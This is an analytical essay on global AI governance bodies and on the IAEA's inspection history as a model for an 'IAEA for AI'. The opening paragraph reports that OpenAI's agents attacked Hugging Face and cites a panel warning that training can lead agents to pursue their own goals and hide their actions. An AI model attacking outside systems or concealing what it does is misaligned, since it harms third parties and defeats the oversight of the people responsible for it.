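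In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a short, more pointed paper about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents over the summer. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's default explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

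The panel responded quickly and gave every government the same account of the attack. But its job is to synthesise existing research, and it has no right to demand OpenAI's records. It therefore depends on what the company and outside researchers disclose about why the agents behaved as they did.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel, which is independent of governments, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the questions the IPCC studies, review its drafts and approve its summaries, so a full assessment takes six to seven years. The AI panel is faster because nobody outside it has to approve its findings, but governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they had no part in.

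The resolution that created the panel also left its working methods vague, and the panel's short papers get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The September paper, its most alarming publication so far, is one of these short papers. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The comparison's author, Tony Oweke, is not a neutral observer, because he negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to have more say over the panel. But the vague rules are a weakness, and Britain also urged the members to agree on procedures and publish them.

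In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel's preliminary report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, but worries that governments will copy the definition into their laws without the part about responsibility.

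A bigger omission is military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the panel's mandate. Governments discuss it separately. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes Assembly resolutions on military AI and a group of government experts discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons. That group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

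### The other report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the first AI summit commissioned in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026. The UN, the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and 29 countries each nominated an adviser for it (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. As at the UN, the experts had full control over the content.

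The Safety Report and the UN panel differ mainly in scope and political standing. The Safety Report covers only the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how well safeguards work. The UN panel also covers farming, education, the environment, child safety and the thousands of languages that AI models handle badly. An official who wants to understand loss of control will learn more from the Safety Report. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak to countries that have no AI industry and were not invited to the first summit.

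Agreement between the UN panel and the Safety Report is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had reached the same conclusions. The panel cites the report repeatedly, including for its warning about timing, and Bengio helped to lead both.

### Promises at the summits

The UN's forum for discussion is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel. All UN members can take part, along with companies, academics and campaign groups. At its first full session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise and an initiative on AI's environmental effects, according to Hickok and colleagues. None of these is mainly about models that their developers cannot control. The next session is in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International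 Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. OpenAI released several new models in the first five of the ten months between the two sessions.

A separate series of summits began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Paris later held an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". As the names changed, the agenda shifted from preventing disasters to spreading AI's benefits.

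| Summit | Main promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A shared scientific assessment of AI's risks | Full reports appeared in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Seoul, May 2024: companies | Publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit | By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had done so |
| Seoul, May 2024: governments | Develop proposals on the level at which risks become severe | Governments agreed on no such level in Paris |
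| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Widen access to AI and its economic benefits | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed voluntary measures |

The companies' pledge in Seoul was stronger than most of today's laws. The companies promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. California later made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, so the pledge influenced legislation. But the companies chose their own limits, and nobody had the authority to penalise those that missed the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI have since weakened some of their commitments, which no summit had the power to prevent.

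The governments' failure to agree on a danger level matters more. Without an agreed level, even a country that wanted to enforce the pledge would not know when a company had broken it.

### Joint tests

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government institutes that test AI. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has its own association of AI safety researchers but was not a member.

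The members run joint tests to check whether their results agree. In one exercise, they gave two models thousands of prompts translated into ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and checked how often the models gave harmful replies. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers also learned how much the results depend on method, such as whether a person or another AI model judges the replies. Any treaty with a danger threshold would need agreed methods, because two governments cannot enforce a limit on hacking ability if their laboratories measure it differently.

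In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes its work fairly well. The network has no models, laboratories or legal powers of its own. No rule requires British or American testers to share with Kenya or Japan what they learn about unreleased models. If a test revealed an urgent danger, members could contact their colleagues in the network, but they would have no agreed procedure for stopping the model.

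### A treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and reduce the risks, and give people a way to complain when a system violates their rights.

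The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has 20 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and the United States, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and by June no other signatory had. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. As of June it still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

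Even in force, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) would not cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. It leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Most training runs would probably fall under that exclusion. The attack on Hugging Face might not, because the tests affected outsiders, but lawyers could dispute this.

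Another difficulty is that the United States and some other countries resisted binding rules for private companies during the negotiations. Under the compromise, each government can either apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so ratification adds little to what European regulators can already do.

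The treaty's members will report to one another at a conference of the parties, but the treaty does not create a court or a body of inspectors. Its main value may be as a minimum standard for countries that have no AI law, and a later agreement could build on it.

### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. Its charter commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance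 body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed. The United States, Britain and the EU's members did not. Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's treaty, so countries evidently do not have to choose between the two.

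WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries, as reported in Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no inspections, compulsory standards or penalties.

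Many members have good reasons to join WAICO. The UN panel found that most countries depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs, so an organisation that offers training and technology would appeal to them. China gains influence over the standards they adopt, and perhaps customers for its models. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the rivalry between the United States and China over AI to the Cold War. WAICO's reach on risk is limited. It might one day help China agree on safety rules with countries that use Chinese models, but none of its members could regulate OpenAI, Google or Anthropic at home.

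### One body or several?

In their 2020 paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered whether the world would do better with a single AI organisation, looking for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other treaties.

One argument for centralising is that a single body can have more authority. The World Trade Organization, for example, is so influential that environmental negotiators have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. A central body is also more efficient, because governments pay for one staff and send one delegation. Small countries benefit most, since they cannot afford to send experts to every meeting. Companies and governments also have less opportunity for "forum shopping", which means taking an issue to the body most likely to give them the answer they want.

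However, large organisations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Also, if a central body's founders design it badly or an industry captures it, no other body is ready to take over. To attract many members, it may have to accept weak rules, and a small group of committed countries might achieve more.

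Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one could be worse than several separate bodies. They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves.

The efficiency argument has held up well. In 2026 a government that wanted to follow the subject had to send people to New Delhi in February, Geneva in early July and Shanghai a week later. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to expand their own mandates. The UN panel calls the existing forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests the UN as a promising place for a permanent one. The suggestion is reasonable, though a UN panel may be inclined to favour the UN.

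The evidence suggests that small bodies with little power act faster. The UN panel analysed the Hugging Face attack within months because no government had to approve its text, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty had one ratification 20 months after it opened for signature. But a treaty that is slow to create can still set up an office that acts quickly. The European Commission, for example, can order a company to withdraw a model without first asking the parliaments of the EU's 27 member states.

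Dividing the work among several bodies has also made it less fragile than it would have been under one. The United States helped to found the testing network and signed the Council of Europe's treaty under President Biden, but voted against the UN panel under President Trump. If the work had depended on one organisation with American money and leadership, much of it might have stopped. Instead, Britain took over coordinating the network, and the scientific reports continued.

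Authority is where the regime complex fails, and the participation of the two leading AI powers helps to explain why.

| Body | United States | China | Strongest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Voted against it | Voted for it | Published findings |
| Global Dialogue | Objected to it | Supports it | Regular talks |
| AI summits | Takes part, but refused the Paris statement | Takes part | Voluntary pledges |
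| Network of institutes | Founding member | Outside | Joint tests |
| Council of Europe treaty | Signed under Biden, no ratification by June 2026 | Outside | Reports by governments on themselves |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Training and cooperation |

Only the summits have regularly attracted both governments, and they produce only voluntary pledges. Merging all six bodies would save money, but it would not create an authority over frontier developers, because none of the six has such authority now. It might also lead one of the two governments to leave. Several of the bodies assess risks and compare test methods tolerably well. Stopping a dangerous training run would require new powers, whether governments gave them to an existing body or to one of the proposed new agencies.

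### Inspection, orders and penalties

None of these bodies can inspect a data centre without permission, compel a developer to hand over a model or punish anyone for a dangerous release. The Council of Europe's treaty will create legal duties once it takes effect, but a government that fails to meet them will mainly face questions from other governments.

The EU shows that countries can give an international institution real power over AI companies, at least within their own market. Its members accepted this kind of authority during decades of economic integration, before any of them had much of a frontier AI industry to protect.

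The UN Security Council, which met to discuss AI in September 2026, could go further. If it decided that a model threatened international peace, it could issue binding orders to any country and back them with sanctions. But the United States and China are both permanent members, and either could veto an order to shut down one of its own companies' models.

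## How does the IAEA work, and how well has it worked?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspectors, which the AI bodies lack. They visit nuclear plants around the world and measure the material there, and the agency can report a government to the UN Security Council over what they find. This is why so many proposals for governing AI take the agency as their model. It checks declared material well, but it has often learned of secret programmes from others, and it relies on governments to act on its findings.

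### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, a report named after the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal warned that inspection alone would not stop other countries from building them. Reactors and bombs need the same uranium and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to produce bomb material. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

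Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a tougher version of the plan to the UN in June. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

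American officials were afraid to disarm in return for a promise. Soviet officials thought the plan would let the Americans keep their bombs for years while an authority with a Western majority took over Soviet mines and factories. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no chance in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

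Historians still argue about whether a gentler offer would have succeeded. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, so neither side trusted the other much.

### A smaller bargain

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. Governments would give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in power stations, hospitals and farming, but they would not have to give up any weapons. Governments approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

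Under its Statute, which appears in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the agency aims to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure "so far as it is able" that its help does not serve a military purpose. The agency was supposed to store the donated uranium and spread it around the world so that no region held too much. Governments preferred to trade directly with one another, so very little of this part of Eisenhower's idea was carried out.

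The IAEA's Statute provides for safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) only on projects that the agency assists or where governments request them, so joining doesn't oblige a country to open all its nuclear plants. The wider duty comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

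The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They qualify because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They voluntarily let the agency inspect some civilian plants but do not have to open their weapons programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular plants and materials. Any member can leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

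The bargain gives poorer countries a practical reason to belong. Scientists at the agency's laboratories outside Vienna use radiation to breed new bananas and sterilise mosquitoes (Di Sario, 2026, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*). But civilian help can contribute to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The disarmament half of the bargain has also disappointed many members, since all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

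After the Gulf War of 1991, the world discovered a serious weakness in the agency's original inspections. Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. They had checked the material Iraq declared but had not entered the buildings where the secret work was under way.

In response, the agency's Board adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and look for traces of secret work. The European Union describes a full safeguards agreement plus this protocol as the current standard for verification, but a country can belong to the NPT without accepting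 the protocol.

### Votes, money and staff

A Board of Governors with 35 member countries makes most important decisions. Under the Statute, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, with some allowance for geography, and all IAEA members elect the other 22. Each country on the Board has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds. No country has a veto, so the Board can condemn a friend of Russia or the United States even if that power objects.

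All 180 members meet once a year as the General Conference, which approves the budget. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, subject to the Conference's approval. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since 2019. The staff of about 2,500 may not take instructions from governments or reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. Without the secrecy rule, companies would have a much stronger reason to keep inspectors out.

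The agency does this work cheaply. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification. The verification budget comes to about €900,000 for each country under safeguards. Members refused to let the overall budget rise even with inflation, which cut €51 million over two years from the original proposal, although the agency was safeguarding a record amount of material. Grossi's chief of cabinet complained to Di Sario that inspectors have to fly for ten hours in economy class and then go straight to a nuclear plant.

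The IAEA's technical reputation can be useful outside inspections. According to Di Sario, the agency helped arrange local ceasefires around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant so that workers could repair the power lines needed to cool its reactors.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Safeguards begin with a government's declaration, which lists its nuclear material and describes the design of each plant that handles it, so that inspectors know where to measure and where someone could remove material unseen. The government must also report new plants, ideally as soon as it decides to build them. Iran stopped giving this early notice, and the IAEA said in June 2025 that this had significantly reduced its ability to check that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful.

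Operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. At regular intervals they measure everything in the plant and calculate how much is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that handles plutonium starts the year with 300 kilograms. It receives 1,200 kilograms, ships out 1,150 and measures 345 at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for is 300 + 1,200 − 1,150 − 345 = 5 kilograms.

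The IAEA compares such results with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, so a gap of 5 kilograms is below the limit. Some physicists think the limit is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

| Material | Significant quantity | How soon inspectors aim to detect a loss |
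|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The harder problem is measurement error. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, and no instrument is perfect. If the typical error in the example is 1 per cent of the plutonium received, or 12 kilograms, a gap of 5 kilograms could easily arise without any theft. To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore gaps of less than about 20 kilograms. They could be 95 per cent sure of catching a theft only if it came to about 40 kilograms or more, enough for five bombs.

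More frequent accounting helps inspectors detect smaller losses. If the same plant balanced its accounts every month, it would receive about 100 kilograms each time, and the typical error would fall to about 1 kilogram. Inspectors could then reliably detect a loss of a little over 3 kilograms in any one month. A thief could still take a smaller amount each month, so the agency doesn't rely on accounting alone.

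### Seals, samples and a finding

Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras where material could leave a plant. If a seal is broken, they measure the contents again, since the break alone doesn't prove theft. During visits, they compare the operator's records with what is there, count fuel rods and take samples for laboratories to analyse. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect the microscopic particles that enrichment plants shed. These particles are very hard to clean up, and a single one can show that somebody enriched uranium further than the government admitted.

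In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. It also wants companies to plan for inspection when they design new reactors. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026) describes a training day on this at the agency's November symposium.

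Analysts in Vienna combine all this with trade records and other information, and the agency draws a conclusion about each country every year. The strongest conclusion is that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which also means the agency found no sign of hidden material. *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), an agency statement reprinted by Energy Jobline, reports that 182 countries had full safeguards agreements in 2024 and 137 of them also had the Additional Protocol. Only 75 received the strongest conclusion. For most of the others, the agency could vouch only for the material they had declared.

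The agency knows least about some countries that are supposed to have almost no nuclear material. Under an old type of agreement, they don't have to submit a first inventory, and inspectors have no right to check what they have. Most are probably as harmless as they seem, but the IAEA says the arrangement significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion about them.

When inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the government to explain it. If the answers are not convincing, the Director General reports to the Board, which can find the country in non-compliance and call on it to correct the problem. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and report the case to the Security Council. The agency cannot impose economic sanctions or use force, a limit that Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, considers central to any comparison with AI. Enforcement therefore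 falls to the Security Council, where the five countries with a veto are also the five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### Iraq

The inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s. In 1991 the Security Council gave them exceptional powers to search the country and destroy what they found, and they dismantled the programme over the next few years. The Council could be this firm because Iraq had just lost a war against a coalition that the Council had authorised.

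By 2002 the American and British governments suspected that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors returned in November, and on 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of this. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain, two of the agency's most powerful members, preferred their own intelligence and invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators eventually confirmed that the agency had been right and that the programme had ended in 1991.

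### North Korea

The agency did its best detective work in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Separated plutonium produces the element americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when the separation took place. The agency's samples pointed to several operations over about three years, which meant North Korea was hiding some plutonium.

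In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and the Board reported it to the Security Council that April. The Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. In 1994, the United States negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years.

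The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty the next month and tested its first bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, but North Korea carried out five more tests. Inspectors returned in 2007 and had to leave again in 2009. In *Safeguards in 2025*, the IAEA promises to be ready to go back "if and when requested".

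Good detection gained some time in this case. Production stayed frozen for years, and negotiators could not have reached the freeze in the same way without knowing about the plutonium. But the Council's first response was weak, and a government willing to accept isolation could leave.

### Syria

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that it said was an almost finished nuclear reactor. The agency had known nothing about the building. Syria cleared the site, and when inspectors visited in 2008 they found particles of processed uranium that Syria could not adequately explain. In 2011 the agency's Board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the report, and the Council took no action.

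The IAEA got its answer about Syria only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024. The new government let inspectors visit several sites in August 2026. Assad's government had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a plant that made its fuel and a storage site, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly in fuel rods. Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb directly, but a reactor can turn some of it into plutonium. The uranium had stayed outside any international control through more than a decade of civil war.

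The Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026. With a government's cooperation, inspectors had established within weeks what an earlier government had concealed for almost 20 years.

### Iran

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors followed up the tip and uncovered nearly two decades of undeclared work, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. This time the Council acted, ordering Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when Iran refused, imposing sanctions in a series of resolutions.

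The sanctions helped to produce a deal in 2015, in which Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections in return for economic relief. The inspections worked well and repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usually used in weapons.

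An older investigation was also unresolved. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded in May that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not credibly explained the uranium traces there. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

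On the same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The inspectors have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States joined the attack, which badly damaged or destroyed Iran's three known enrichment plants. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attack. Iran let inspectors back into many undamaged sites that autumn, but the UN also restored its earlier sanctions. A second war began in February 2026.

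An interim peace accord in June seemed to allow inspections to resume. Grossi said it gave inspectors access, although an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Inspectors would first have checked whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing. By November they still had not reached the bombed plants. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

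Nobody outside Iran can now verify where its highly enriched uranium is. The agency estimates that before the 2025 attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. That is consistent with Grossi's warning, reported in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to.

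On 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight countries abstained. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can block it. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi pleaded with Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but it had still not done so in late November.

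Iran argues that the attacks caused its non-compliance and made safe access to the bombed plants impossible. The attacks don't explain the undeclared sites, which are more than 20 years old, and the agency sees no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed plants. But Iran had inspectors in its declared plants when two nuclear-armed countries bombed them, and other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors offers little protection.

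### The bombs nobody built

These four cases make the agency look worse than it is, because a country that quietly decides against a bomb doesn't make the news. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. The agency then spent two years checking South Africa's records and found no sign that the country had kept any material.

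Inspections are not the only reason more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. But a government is more likely to do without a bomb if it believes its neighbours are doing the same, and the IAEA gives it some evidence that they are. Providing this evidence is probably the agency's greatest contribution, and also the hardest to measure.

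### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and requires every member, without exception, to destroy its chemical weapons. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, under the OPCW's supervision. The United States and Russia had owned most of them. The IAEA has never been able to do anything comparable with the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers.

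OPCW inspectors also formally have a stronger right of access. Wasil explains that any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin 12 hours after notice. But no government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared exposing their intelligence sources or prompting a request against themselves.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Russia helped negotiate the deal, and international teams removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but Syria had not declared everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syria's government used sarin again in 2017, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

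The other members partly got around the veto. In 2018 they empowered the OPCW itself to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. They could not impose UN sanctions, because Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

Russia has been even harder to deal with. In 2024 the United States accused it of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW confirmed that samples from the front contained riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids as a weapon of war, but it did not formally investigate who was responsible. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a November 2023 vote, but it remained a member of the organisation and could veto any Security Council attempt to punish it.

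## What would an IAEA for AI do?

An IAEA for AI is any proposed international body that would set rules for advanced AI and check whether developers follow them. Politicians and executives have endorsed the idea since 2023, usually in a sentence or two. Few have explained who would have to join or what would happen to a country that refused, although the IAEA's history suggests that these questions matter at least as much as the quality of the inspectors. Academics have proposed more detailed designs, which differ on whether inspectors should visit data centres or government offices.

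### Who has called for one

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), one of the most specific early statements on the subject, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would supervise any project above a certain level of ability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether models met safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed them. Altman and his colleagues thought tracking chips and electricity might make this workable. They wanted the agency to concentrate on threats to humanity's existence and let individual countries decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

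They didn't suggest a figure for the threshold, name the countries that would have to join or say what the authority could do if one stayed out. They proposed that companies first adopt some of the rules voluntarily and that individual countries then impose them. Voluntary adoption has made some progress, since OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted outside assessors in 2026, but national law is well behind. In the same post, they raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on how fast the most capable models improve, more than three years before Amodei called for something similar.

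UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an IAEA for AI three weeks after OpenAI did, at a press conference transcribed in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He liked the IAEA because it had deep expertise and some regulatory powers, "even if limited". When a reporter asked what an AI version would look like, he said that only member states could create one.

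In July 2023, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres mentioned three possible models for a new UN body: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel has no inspectors and makes no rules, so governments could welcome his proposal without accepting any supervision, and that is roughly what they did. In 2024, an advisory body that Guterres had appointed declined to recommend an agency, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. The General Assembly then created a scientific panel and a forum for discussion.

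Altman returned to the subject at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI, and especially to respond rapidly to change. He expected early forms of superintelligence within a couple of years. He also warned that concentrating AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). His proposal was vaguer than the 2023 version, which included audits, inspections and limits on deployment. The IAEA is also an odd model for a rapid response, since its Board took about four years to report Iran to the Security Council over its secret enrichment plant.

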